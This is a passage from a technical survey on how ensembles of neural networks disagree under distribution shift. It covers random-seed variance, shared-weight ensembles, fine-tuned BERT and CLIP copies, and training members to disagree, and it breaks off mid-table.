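In the linear model, a tiny change to the initial weights can cause only a tiny change in the trained predictions, but in real networks the effect can be much larger. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained pairs of small ResNets on CIFAR-10 with identical random seeds, but multiplied one randomly chosen weight in one network of each pair by 1.001 before training. After 128 epochs (passes through the training data), the two networks disagreed on an average of 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for pairs with entirely different seeds.

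Jordan's experiment replicates an earlier finding by Cecilia Summers and Michael Dinneen. In short runs, networks that differed by one weight disagreed on 7.0% to 7.5% of pictures, compared with about 8.5% for networks with different seeds. Changing only the first batch of training data, or the numerical precision of the first step, had a similar effect to changing one weight. The difference between the networks grows during training, and the later Jordan changed the weight, the less they disagreed.

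This may explain why earlier studies came to different conclusions about whether initial weights or data order matter more. If training runs long enough, either one alone can produce nearly all the variation. In 64-epoch runs, the standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.158 percentage points when only the initial weights varied, and 0.160 when the data order and the random changes to the training images also varied. The members of a deep ensemble therefore don't need very different starting weights to disagree. But Jordan measured disagreement only on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so these results don't show whether changing one weight would produce as much disagreement under shift.

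### Why ID disagreement can duplicate the error rate

On in-distribution data, the rate at which separate training runs disagree is often close to the networks' error rate. This result comes from Yiding Jiang and colleagues, and Jordan gives a short proof of it. The proof assumes class-wise calibration, which means that among the pictures that 30% of training runs would classify as a cat, 30% are cats, and that the same holds for every class and percentage.

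For a given picture, let q_c be the share of runs that predict class c. Two independent runs agree with probability Σ_c q_c². With class-wise calibration, the chance that one run is right, averaged over pictures with the same shares, is also Σ_c q_c². Therefore

expected disagreement rate = expected error rate

When this holds, choosing the deep ensemble with the most ID disagreement is the same as choosing the one with the least accurate members.

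The equality between disagreement and error can fail under shift. For the ResNet-50s that D'Amour and colleagues trained, disagreement was close to the error rate on ImageNet, but on ObjectNet disagreement was 50.9% and the error rate was 74.1%. The gap arose because the networks made the same mistakes far more often than they would under class-wise calibration.

### Lucky runs under shift

Jordan also trained 1,000 ResNet-18s on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, and measured how much their accuracy varied. Some of this variation occurs because the test set is finite, so two networks that are equally accurate over the whole distribution may still score differently on the particular pictures in the test set. Jordan estimated this part and subtracted it, which left the amount accuracy would vary on an unlimited supply of pictures from the same distribution.

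| Test images | Standard deviation of accuracy between runs |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.034 points |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.071 points |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R (art, cartoons and other renditions) | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 points |

The underlying variance of accuracy equals the average covariance between a network's errors on two randomly chosen pictures. On in-distribution data, this covariance is almost zero. In an example from Jordan, 36.2% of 60,000 networks classified one CIFAR-10 picture correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these outcomes were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and 21.83% did.

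The covariance is larger on sketches. A network that does well on one sketch is slightly more likely to do well on others, as expected if some runs happen to learn features that suit drawings. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, which both contain many sketch-like pictures, was correlated across runs (R² = 0.14). For every other pair of test sets, R² was below 0.01, so a network's ID accuracy barely predicted whether it would be one of the better runs under shift.

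These figures measure accuracy, not disagreement. They show that members trained with the same recipe have similar accuracy even on these shifted datasets, so an ensemble's gain over its best member should be close to its gain over the average member. This was not the case for the mixed pools described earlier.

Jordan takes the larger variation under shift as support for a theory by Benjamin Cohen-Wang and colleagues. In a simple model trained from scratch, they found that predictions depend more on the initial weights when inputs lie outside the range of the training data, much as in Young's linear case. But Jordan's runs also varied in data order and random changes to the training images, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the initial weights.

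### Members that share their weights

A tiny difference in starting weights can lead separately trained networks to different predictions, but much larger differences may have little effect if the networks share most of their weights. BatchEnsemble is a method that stores one weight matrix W for all members and gives each member i two short lists of numbers, r_i and s_i, for each layer. The weight in row a and column b is then

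W_i[a, b] = W[a, b] × r_i[a] × s_i[b]

With four members, a BatchEnsemble version of ResNet-18 has 11.22 million parameters, compared with 44.71 million for four separate networks.

In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, the entries of r_i and s_i started at random values with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, so the members began with quite different weights. After training, their predictions were nearly identical. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between members was 0.002 on CIFAR-10, 0.008 on the corrupted images and 0.010 on SVHN, compared with 0.277 on SVHN for the deep ensemble. A smaller experiment with handwritten digits also found almost no disagreement on ID, corrupted or OOD images, and the members' weights pointed in nearly the same direction.

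A likely reason is that all members update the same matrix, so they can't become as different from each other as separately trained networks do. The BatchEnsemble's divergence still rose about fourfold from ordinary to corrupted images, nearly the same factor as the deep ensemble's. Disagreement can therefore increase by a large factor under shift and still be very small.

A second version gave the members more freedom by changing individual values inside the network's image filters.

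| | BatchEnsemble | More flexible version |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon divergence, CIFAR-10 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 93.1% |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence, CIFAR-10-C | 0.008 | 0.039 |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10-C | 54.7% | 52.1% |

The flexible version was about five times as diverse on both ID and corrupted data, but it was less accurate on both.

The networks trained for only 75 epochs. The original BatchEnsemble experiments used larger networks and 250 to 375 epochs, and the reported results were better. Disagreement between members was not reported for those experiments, so the low diversity may not extend to larger networks or longer training.

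Ensemble members that share weights can still disagree. Choi and colleagues multiplied each shared weight by 1 plus a member-specific number and varied the scale of those numbers' random initial values. At the smallest scale, 0.1, members hardly disagreed, and letting them differ in more complex ways had little effect. At larger scales, disagreement rose to 5–6% on an income-prediction dataset.

Initialisation scale can therefore control disagreement in both Young's linear model and trained neural networks. Choi and colleagues tested only on in-distribution tabular data, so they don't show how the scale affects disagreement under shift.

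### Similar features, different predictions

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Deep Multi-Comprehension Ensemble*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) argue that different initialisations provide little diversity. They compared ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 by their features in the last layer before the output.

The main measure, the self-coupling index, tests whether a simple transformation can turn one network's features into another's. A linear map, plus a constant, is fitted on a small sample of training pictures and applied to the features of the test pictures. The transformed features are then matched with those of the other network to keep the total distance small. The index is close to 1 if most pictures are matched with themselves and close to 0 if few are.

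They also measured the loss barrier between two networks. Because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, they first reordered one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible. They then moved in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and recorded how far the loss rose above the average of its values at the two ends.

| Training of the two networks | Self-coupling index | Loss barrier |
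|---|---|---|
| Both with ordinary classification, different initialisations | 0.861 | 0.10 |
| Classification and supervised contrastive learning | 0.203 | 2.12 |
| Classification and SimCLR | 0.091 | 2.36 |

Changing the training task altered a network's features much more than changing its random initialisation did. The tasks included supervised contrastive learning, which trains a network to give pictures of the same class similar features, and SimCLR, which uses no labels and trains a network to recognise altered versions of the same picture. Two classification networks trained on different random 80% samples of the data had similar features.

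Xu and colleagues suggest that this similarity explains why Abe and colleagues found no special benefit from ensemble diversity. Abe and colleagues also tested mixed-architecture ensembles, but those results don't rule out this explanation, because the ensemble members also trained on the same classification task.

Networks with similar features can still make different predictions. Suppose two networks each have one feature for an animal's shape and one for the background. The first network's output layer uses only shape, and the second's uses only background. Their features would align perfectly because they are identical, but the networks would disagree on every picture of a cow on sand or a camel on grass.

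Two networks with a low loss barrier between them could still disagree on shifted pictures. Reordering a network's neurons, together with their connections, doesn't change its predictions, so it can't remove any disagreement between the two networks. The barrier is also calculated from loss on CIFAR-10, where accurate networks mostly agree, so it doesn't directly measure how their predictions differ on shifted pictures.

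Fort and colleagues compared predictions directly and found clear differences between initialisations. Networks with the same architecture and training task also showed high disagreement on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on ObjectNet. The evidence from Xu and colleagues therefore supports the narrower claim that networks trained on the same task learn features that are easy to align. Such networks can still use those features differently, and a shift can reveal the difference.

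## Starting from the same or different pretrained models

Many networks start from a pretrained model, one already trained on a large, general collection of text or images, and are then fine-tuned, or trained further, on a narrower task. Fine-tuning often changes the weights only a little, so ensemble members that share a pretrained model have less opportunity to become different than members trained from random weights. How much the fine-tuned members disagree under distribution shift depends on which parts of the fine-tuning were random.

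### What stays random in fine-tuning

A pretrained model turns an input into a list of numbers called features. To use it as a classifier, researchers usually add a new output layer, or head, that converts the features into a score for each class. Linear probing trains only the head and keeps the pretrained weights fixed. Full fine-tuning trains all the weights, usually for a few epochs and with a small learning rate, so each step changes them only slightly.

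If the members share their pretrained weights, four sources of randomness remain:

- the starting weights of the new head
- the order of the training examples
- the choice of training examples, if each member gets its own subset
- dropout during training

Ensembles of models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model often produce little benefit. Kobayashi, Kiyono and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model*, fine-tuned copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, to decide whether two sentences have the same meaning. An ensemble of five copies raised accuracy from 83.5% to only 84.3%. They then removed 30% of BERT's weights from each copy before fine-tuning, with the removed weights differing partly between copies. The copies were about as accurate as before but disagreed more, and the ensemble reached 85.1%.

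The same method didn't help on every task. For classifying the sentiment of film reviews, it increased the ensemble gain from 0.55 to 0.81 points but made the individual copies 0.29 points less accurate, so the ensemble's accuracy stayed at 91.9%. Kobayashi, Kiyono and colleagues tested only on ID data, so these results don't show whether the extra disagreement would help under shift.

### A hundred copies of BERT

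McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT that differed only in the starting weights of the head and the order of the training examples. They trained the copies on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and used a held-out part of MNLI as ID data.

The OOD test, HANS, targets shortcuts that work well on MNLI. One is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This gives the wrong answer for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". HANS has only two answers, implied or not implied, so guessing would be right half the time.

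| Test sentences | Least accurate copy | Average | Most accurate copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (ID) | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, same words, implied | 93% | 96% | 98% |
| HANS, same words, not implied | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| – subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| – extra phrase, as in "the judge behind the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| – passive turned into active | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The copies' accuracies on MNLI were within 1.2 points of each other, and two copies agreed on 93.1% of the examples on average. On the HANS sentences where the word-overlap shortcut fails, their accuracies were up to 50 points apart, so the most and least accurate copies must have disagreed on at least half of those sentences.

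By contrast, all 100 networks got nearly all of the passive sentences wrong, so they almost never disagreed. The same networks can therefore disagree on one kind of OOD sentence and make the same errors on another.

McCoy and colleagues did not combine the copies' predictions, but the average accuracy of the copies limits how well a majority vote could do. The average copy was right on 19% of the sentences with subject and object swapped. A correct majority needs more than half of the votes, so a vote of all 100 copies would be right on less than 40% of these sentences, however the copies' errors were distributed. The best single copy was right on 66%, but choosing by MNLI accuracy would not have found it.

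The copies' weights also differed in a way that did not show in their ID accuracy. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding by Juneja and colleagues, who grouped the 100 copies by whether a path of low loss connects their weights. The two groups were almost the same as those formed by accuracy on the HANS sentences with overlapping words. Copies that start from the same pretrained weights can therefore end up in separate low-loss regions, which would make averaging their weights risky.

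Different random seeds can also produce members of unequal quality. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on the same sentence-comparison task that Kobayashi, Kiyono and colleagues used. After subtracting the variation caused by the finite test set, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 points for the larger one. For the smaller model, the 15% of runs with the best validation scores were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. Some runs of the larger model were worse than others, so disagreement between its copies could partly reflect weak members.

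Fine-tuning settings, like random seeds, can change accuracy under distribution shift much more than in-distribution accuracy. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) studied CLIP, a model pretrained to match pictures from the web with their captions. Fine-tuning with two different learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points.

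### Random heads, data order and data subsets

Saxena and colleagues compared three of the sources of randomness by varying one at a time in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024). For each source, they fine-tuned many copies of one pretrained model for different lengths of time. They then checked whether ID and OOD agreement between copies had the same linear relationship as ID and OOD accuracy, a pattern Baek and colleagues had found in networks trained from scratch.

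With random heads, the two lines usually matched. With different data orders or subsets, the copies' accuracy fell on OOD data, but their agreement stayed much closer to its ID level because they made largely the same mistakes as one another.

To measure how much this matters, Saxena and colleagues used the agreement line to predict each copy's OOD accuracy without labels. The table gives the average error of these predictions as a percentage of the true accuracy. If a copy's accuracy is 40% and the prediction is 50%, the error is 25%. In the subset experiments, each copy trained on its own random 10% of the data.

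| Model and shift | Random heads | Data order | Data subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, linear probing, CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10-C | 14.64% | 37.01% | 35.85% |
| CLIP, full fine-tuning, CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10-C | 29.37% | 69.98% | 33.57% |
| GPT2-Medium, full fine-tuning, questions on Wikipedia to questions on Reddit | 3.48% | 9.59% | 13.94% |
| OPT-125M, full fine-tuning, MNLI to another sentence-pair dataset | 11.70% | 15.40% | 15.50% |
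| GPT2-Medium, linear probing, MNLI to another sentence-pair dataset | 5.9% | 6.7% | 5.3% |

Random heads gave the smallest error in the first four rows, but their advantage over data subsets was small for fully fine-tuned CLIP. In the last row, data subsets did slightly better. The source of diversity also mattered little when GPT2 wrote out its answers instead of selecting them from a passage. That version had no new head, so the random starting weights were in small matrices added for fine-tuning.

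Even with random heads, an error of 29.37% is large. For some CIFAR-10-C corruptions, ID and OOD agreement are only loosely linearly related, and predictions are often poor. In a separate test that excluded such corruptions, the error for linear-probed CLIP was about 5%.

When Saxena and colleagues repeated the comparison with every copy training on the same share of the data, random heads still gave the best match between the two lines, so the smaller amount of data in each subset doesn't explain the overall pattern.

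The paper calls each set of copies an ensemble but never combines their predictions, so its results are about disagreement and estimating accuracy, not the gain from averaging.

### Why the starting head can matter

Saxena and colleagues offer no theory for the importance of random heads, but a linear model suggests one possible reason. Suppose linear probing minimises squared error by gradient descent. Write w₀ for a head's starting weight in some direction of the feature space, and w* for the weight that best fits the training data. After t steps with learning rate η, the weight is

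w_t = w* + (1 − ηλ)ᵗ × (w₀ − w*)

where λ is the average squared size of the training features in that direction. If the features are large in a direction, the random starting weight soon disappears. If they are small, it can survive for a long time.

With a learning rate of 0.1, for instance, 100 steps remove nearly all of the starting error when λ is 1, but leave 90% of it when λ is 0.01. The random weight that remains in a low-λ direction has little effect on ID predictions, because the ID features are small in that direction. If shift makes those features larger, members with different starting heads can begin to disagree.

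Members that differ only in data order start with the same head, so they keep nearly the same leftover weight, which can push them all towards the same mistake. The same is true of members trained on different data subsets, except that each subset also has its own best-fitting weights.

This is a gradual version of Young's linear model, in which the training data never change some weights. It also explains why random heads may stop mattering if training continues long enough. In the example above, almost none of the starting error would remain after 10,000 steps, even when λ is 0.01. Consistent with this, Wortsman and colleagues found negligible diversity between two linear classifiers trained on the same CLIP features, and they attribute this to both classifiers converging to similar solutions.

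By contrast, when Saxena and colleagues trained ResNet-18s from scratch on CIFAR-10 for up to 200 epochs, agreement followed the accuracy line whichever source of randomness they varied. This fits Jordan's finding that a tiny early difference can grow into nearly the full amount of disagreement over a long training run, since light fine-tuning gives such differences less time to grow.

### The same ID score from different sources

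Two fine-tuned ensembles can have the same ID disagreement rate but very different rates under shift. Suppose the members of each ensemble disagree on 5% of CIFAR-10 images. If the members of one have different random heads, their agreement follows the line that Baek and colleagues fitted for CIFAR-10.1, while if the members of the other differ only in data order, their disagreement stays at 5% on OOD data.

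| | Random heads | Data order |
|---|---|---|
| ID disagreement rate | 5% | 5% |
| OOD disagreement rate | 11.4% | 5% |
| Largest possible gain from a vote of three on OOD data | 5.7 points | 2.5 points |

The last row assumes that the three members never give three different answers. Each input that splits them two against one then adds 2/3 to the total disagreement and at most 1/3 to the gain, so the gain can't exceed half the disagreement rate. The actual gain could be much smaller or even negative.

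ID disagreement could also rank sources of randomness in the wrong order. Saxena and colleagues cite earlier work on networks trained from scratch, in which data subsets produced slightly more ID disagreement than random initialisation. Someone who applied that ranking to lightly fine-tuned models might choose data subsets, although random heads usually lead to a larger increase in disagreement under shift. Diversity scores are therefore easier to interpret when the ensembles being compared have the same source of randomness.

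### Different pretrained models

Members can also start from different pretrained models, but this could make their agreement hard to predict, because some pairs of models may have been trained on more similar data than others.

For language models, Saxena and colleagues found that agreement was still predictable. They fine-tuned 11 models from the OPT, GPT and Llama families, with up to 7 billion parameters, to answer questions and compare sentences. The models had been pretrained on different mixtures of books, web pages and online discussions, yet their accuracies all followed the same line, and agreement between models with different origins followed nearly the same one. When tests combined different pretrained models with random heads, the error in predicted OOD scores was 3.6% for questions on Reddit and 2.9% for the other sentence-pair dataset.

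Unlike the language models, image classifiers built on CLIP and on several other pretrained models follow different accuracy lines, according to results cited by Saxena and colleagues. Two such classifiers can have the same ImageNet accuracy but different accuracy under shift. Saxena and colleagues suspect that the language models shared a line because their pretraining data were more alike.

The choice of pretrained models may therefore matter for an ensemble of image models because it can make the members' errors less alike and can bring in a member that is unusually accurate under distribution shift. A diversity score doesn't separate these two effects.

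### Different training methods on ImageNet

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, tested how much the training method affects ensemble diversity. They paired a standard ResNet-50 with dozens of other networks and averaged each pair's raw scores. They limited the main analysis to networks with an ImageNet accuracy between 74% and 78% so that differences in accuracy would not confound the comparison.

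Some of the partners were zero-shot models, which classify pictures without training on ImageNet's labels. CLIP does this by comparing a picture with descriptions such as "a photo of a dog" and choosing the class whose description matches best. ALIGN is a similar model with different pretraining data.

| Partner of the ResNet-50 | Partner's accuracy | Correctness disagreement | Ensemble accuracy |
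|---|---|---|---|
| Another ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 8.5% | 77.3% |
| EfficientNet-B0, a different architecture | 76.9% | 11.4% | 78.7% |
| SimCLR, pretrained on ImageNet without labels | 75.6% | 12.8% | 78.4% |
| Small CLIP with a head trained on ImageNet | 75.7% | 16.9% | 80.4% |
| Zero-shot ALIGN | 75.5% | 23.0% | 83.4% |

The ResNet-50 was about 76% accurate on its own. Adding ALIGN improved accuracy by about 7 points, while adding a second ResNet-50 improved it by about 1 point. Among ensemble members of similar accuracy, more disagreement on ImageNet was associated with a larger gain on ImageNet.

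The ensemble of a ResNet-50 and ALIGN was also right more often when only one member was right. From the accuracies in the table, we estimate that it was right in roughly four-fifths of these cases, compared with three-fifths for the ensemble of two ResNet-50s. These estimates assume that averaging rarely changes the result when both members are right or both are wrong.

Confidence explains much of the difference. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that when only one of two models was right, it tended to be the more confident one if they had been trained very differently. This was not the case for two ResNet-50s. The small CLIP model was relatively strong on human-made objects and the ResNet-50 on natural ones, so each could correct the other on different kinds of picture.

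More disagreement didn't guarantee a better ensemble when the members' accuracy varied. A small zero-shot CLIP model with 63.3% accuracy had more correctness disagreement with the ResNet-50 than ALIGN did (26.8% against 23.0%), but the ensemble of that CLIP model and the ResNet-50 was only 78.0% accurate.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues did not test any of these ensembles on shifted versions of ImageNet. In their only test on another dataset, they joined the features of two models and trained a new classifier to recognise Pascal VOC's 20 kinds of object. This measures how useful the features are for a new task, not how accurate an ensemble stays when the data shifts. The rise to 83.4% is therefore strong evidence that diversity can predict ensemble gain on the same data, but it doesn't show that ImageNet diversity predicts the gain on OOD data.

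### Combining a zero-shot model with a fine-tuned one

Wortsman and colleagues did test such combinations under shift. Zero-shot CLIP has high effective robustness, but fine-tuning it on ImageNet reduces that robustness while raising its ImageNet accuracy. They therefore combined the zero-shot model with its fine-tuned version.

When fine-tuning changes only the head, averaging the two heads' weights is the same as averaging the models' raw scores, because the scores are linear in those weights:

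combined scores = (1 − α) × zero-shot scores + α × fine-tuned scores

The table gives results for equal weights (α = 0.5), averaged over ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, sketches, artistic renditions and ImageNet-A (photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified). The table also includes an EfficientNet-B6 trained independently of CLIP.

| | ImageNet | Average of five shifted datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 76.6% | 73.4% |
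| CLIP with a fine-tuned head | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| Zero-shot CLIP + CLIP with a fine-tuned head | 83.7% | 75.9% |
| EfficientNet-B6 | 86.5% | 62.3% |
| Zero-shot CLIP + EfficientNet-B6 | 86.2% | 75.9% |

Combining EfficientNet-B6 with CLIP raised its accuracy under distribution shift by 13.6 points while lowering its ImageNet accuracy by only 0.3 points. This is a clear exception to Abe and colleagues' finding that ensembles follow the same line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy as single networks.

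Much of the improvement comes from CLIP's own accuracy under shift. On the shifted data, both ensembles beat zero-shot CLIP, their best member, by 2.5 points, which is much less than 13.6 points. For the two CLIP models, the gain over the average member was nearly the same with shift (2.9 points) as without it (2.8 points).

Averaging the weights of the two versions did even better when all of CLIP's layers were fine-tuned, reaching 86.8% accuracy on ImageNet and 76.9% under distribution shift. Averaging their predictions gave similarly favourable results but required running both networks.

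Adding models with different pretraining data may help much less. A study by Mustafa and colleagues, cited by Wortsman and colleagues, compared an ensemble of 15 models trained on one dataset with an ensemble of a similar number of models pretrained on different datasets. The second ensemble was only 0.8 to 1.6 points more accurate under distribution shift.

### Which model is more confident

Averaging two models' scores can be better than using either model alone because the more confident one has more influence. Suppose a fine-tuned model and a zero-shot model disagree about whether a picture shows a cat or a dog. If the fine-tuned model scores the right class 4 points higher and the zero-shot model scores the wrong class 1 point higher, the average favours the right class by 1.5 points. On a sketch, the fine-tuned model may instead favour the wrong class by 1 point and the zero-shot model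 the right class by 3, so the average favours the right class by 1 point.

To test whether this happens, Wortsman and colleagues measured each model's margin, the difference between its highest and second-highest raw scores. The fine-tuned model had the larger average margin on ImageNet, and the zero-shot model had the larger one under distribution shift. When the two models disagreed, the ensemble's prediction matched the zero-shot model's more often than the fine-tuned model's on every shifted dataset except ImageNetV2, which closely resembles ImageNet.

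The zero-shot model can help even when it is inaccurate. On satellite images, its accuracy in its worst region was only 23.8%. Averaging its weights with those of a fully fine-tuned version still raised worst-region accuracy from 46.0% to 49.5%, while ID accuracy fell by 0.3 points. Averaging predictions instead of weights might not have worked as well.

### What ImageNet diversity revealed

Wortsman and colleagues compared the zero-shot and fine-tuned models with pairs of linear classifiers that used the same CLIP features but were trained on different halves of ImageNet. The zero-shot and fine-tuned pair was more diverse on both ImageNet and the shifted data, so ID diversity correctly predicted which kind of pair would disagree more under shift.

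But part of that ID diversity came from unequal accuracy. The two models' ImageNet accuracies were 8.6 points apart, so exactly one of them had to be correct on at least 8.6% of the images. The comparison also doesn't test whether pairs of zero-shot and fine-tuned models with more ImageNet diversity gain more from ensembling under distribution shift.

Diversity measured on ImageNet doesn't reveal the change in confidence either. The fine-tuned model is more accurate and more confident on ImageNet, and the zero-shot model becomes the more confident one only on the shifted pictures. Measuring the margins requires no labels, so someone with unlabelled OOD pictures could check for this change before choosing an ensemble. They would still need some labels to know whether the more confident model was right.

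## Training networks to disagree

Most of the comparisons so far involve ensembles that happened to differ in diversity, so other differences between them could explain the results. A more direct test is to increase diversity on purpose and see whether OOD accuracy rises. The outcome depends on which data the members are pushed to disagree on. Pushing large networks to disagree on their training data usually makes the ensemble worse, but doing so on suitable unlabelled data from elsewhere has sometimes made them far more accurate under shift.

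### Disagreement on the training data

The simplest approach is to add a diversity term to the training loss. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe and colleagues trained the members of each ensemble together to minimise

average member loss − s × diversity on the training data

A positive weight s on the diversity term encourages diversity, a negative s discourages it, and s = 0 gives ordinary training. The experiments tested four diversity terms: the Jensen gap, the variance of the true-class probabilities, and two versions of Jensen-Shannon divergence. With the Jensen gap, setting s = 1 trains only the averaged prediction, regardless of how well each member performs.

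They trained 574 ensembles on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and two similar image collections. The small networks were ResNet-8 and LeNet, and the large ones included ResNet-18, VGG-11 and DenseNets. In the table, an ensemble counts as better or worse than ordinary ensembles if its accuracy differed from theirs by more than two standard errors.

| | Worse | No clear change | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small networks, diversity encouraged | 12 | 7 | 66 |
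| Large networks, diversity encouraged | 82 | 38 | 14 |
| Small networks, diversity discouraged | 46 | 33 | 3 |
| Large networks, diversity discouraged | 40 | 78 | 37 |

The paper's main text gives slightly different totals for some groups, but the pattern is the same. On ImageNet, an ordinary ensemble of three ResNet-18s was 71.49% accurate. Encouraging diversity with the Jensen gap lowered accuracy to 71.10% at s = 0.5 and 70.16% at s = 0.9. Slightly discouraging diversity (s = −0.1) gave 71.37%, too close to the ordinary result to count as a difference.

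The added term made the members more diverse on test data, but in large networks the members' own losses usually rose by more than the diversity did.

Abe and colleagues attribute the harm to predictions that are already confident and correct. Suppose two members both give the true class a probability of 0.99. They can disagree more only if at least one of them becomes less confident. If one drops to 0.60, the average falls to 0.795 and the ensemble's log loss rises from 0.01 to 0.23. Two unsure members that both give the true class 0.5 can disagree more without changing the average, since one can move to 0.7 and the other to 0.3.

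Large networks make many confident, correct predictions. An ensemble of ResNet-50s had a confidence above 0.9 on about 55% of ImageNet's validation pictures and was right on about 95% of those. Ideally, training would increase disagreement only on pictures that the ensemble would otherwise get wrong, but the loss does not identify those pictures in advance. An ordinary ensemble would usually have been right on the test pictures where members of the ensembles trained to disagree did so most.

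If this explanation is correct, the harm should disappear when outputs have no upper limit, because one member's overestimate can then cancel another's underestimate. Abe and colleagues tested this by training large networks with squared error on unbounded outputs. Encouraging diversity improved 12 of 16 such ensembles. Label smoothing, which trains networks to be less confident, reduced the harm in ordinary classification but did not remove it.

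Abe and colleagues also tested the large CIFAR-10 networks under a mild shift, using CIFAR-10.1. Encouraging ID diversity again lowered accuracy, and discouraging it did little harm or even helped. Accuracy on the line would predict this drop in OOD accuracy, because encouraging diversity had also lowered ID accuracy.

Diversity doesn't have to make the members worse, because it can come from combining different architectures without changing how any network is trained. Abe and colleagues built more than 1,000 further ensembles from existing networks, most of them by mixing architectures with similar performance. Among ensembles with equally good members, the mixed ones did slightly better than those with a single architecture. But the ensembles with the lowest loss had the strongest members and very little diversity, both on ID data and on CINIC-10 and ImageNet-C.

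Strong networks of different designs tend to make similar predictions, so choosing the most diverse ensemble would have meant choosing weaker members. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity, because member accuracy varied too. In a related experiment, ensembles of ResNets kept improving as the networks got wider or deeper, while their diversity first rose and then fell.

### Disagreement near the training data and on noise

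A loss that depends only on predictions for the training data does not push ensemble members to differ elsewhere. Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019) demonstrate this in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* with points on a plane. The training points leave large gaps, so two classifiers can agree on every training point and disagree throughout the gaps. Networks trained from different random starts learned almost the same boundary between the classes. Negative correlation learning, an older method that rewards members for deviating from their average in opposite directions, moved the boundaries among the training points but hardly changed them elsewhere.

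Ross and colleagues instead train the members to respond differently to small changes in the input. A network's gradient at an input x, written ∇f(x), is the direction in which a small change to x raises the output fastest. Their method, local independence training, minimises

sum of the members' losses + λ × sum over pairs of the average cos²(∇f(x), ∇g(x))

where f and g are two members and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The squared cosine is 1 when the gradients lie along the same line and 0 when they are at right angles. At right angles, the small change that affects one member most has no effect on the other.

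Two members would satisfy the penalty even if both correctly predict "cow", as long as one responds only to the animal and the other only to the background. This kind of diversity therefore need not conflict with accuracy on the training data.

Ross and colleagues tested the method by training on the half of each dataset closest to its centre and evaluating on the outer half. The table gives the AUC, the probability that an ensemble ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Amended cross-entropy is another method that diversifies training predictions.

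| Dataset | Independent training | Negative correlation learning | Amended cross-entropy | Local independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Ionosphere | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Sonar | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| SPECTF | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Electricity | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

Local independence had a clear advantage on two datasets and roughly matched independent training on the others. Ross and colleagues conclude that methods that diversify only training predictions often do poorly under mild drift. Their results are more mixed, since both such methods helped on Ionosphere but did worse than independent training on Sonar and SPECTF. With a random train-test split instead, all the methods were within 0.04 of one another on every dataset.

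Ross and colleagues also gave every method some help by using labelled examples from the outer half to choose λ and the number of members. Nobody would have such examples before an unknown shift.

A test on hospital records suggests that the method helps most when many different models fit the training data. With only 1,000 training examples, ensembles trained for local independence predicted deaths in intensive care with an AUC of 0.711, compared with 0.697 for negative correlation learning and 0.684 for independent training. With the full dataset of over a million visits, every method scored between 0.750 and 0.753.

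Pushing ensemble members to make different predictions can make them useless. When Ross and colleagues set the strength of negative correlation learning too high in an ensemble of two on the same records, one member predicted death for every patient and the other predicted survival. The two disagreed as much as possible, but neither could distinguish patients who died from those who survived.

Local independence is harder to apply to images. Most small changes to an image's pixels don't produce another realistic image, so two networks can have gradients at right angles and still agree on every image they are likely to be given.

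Mehrtens, González and Mukhopadhyay (2022), in *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization*, report a more encouraging result for images. Their method, Sample Diversity, trains the members to differ on images of random noise. For each noise image, it scales the members' vectors of raw class scores to the same length and rewards vectors that are at right angles. For two vectors with cosine similarity c, the reward is log(1 − c²), which is 0 at right angles and falls without limit as c approaches 1.

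They compared this with other methods in ensembles of five ResNet-20s trained on CIFAR-10. One of these, ADP, requires the members to spread their probability differently only over the wrong classes.

| Method | Where members have to differ | CIFAR-10 | Most severe corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent training | nowhere | 93.6% | 54.3% |
| Negative correlation | training pictures | 93.4% | 53.8% |
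| ADP | training pictures, wrong classes only | 93.3% | 54.9% |
| Sample Diversity | random noise | 93.3% | 57.9% |

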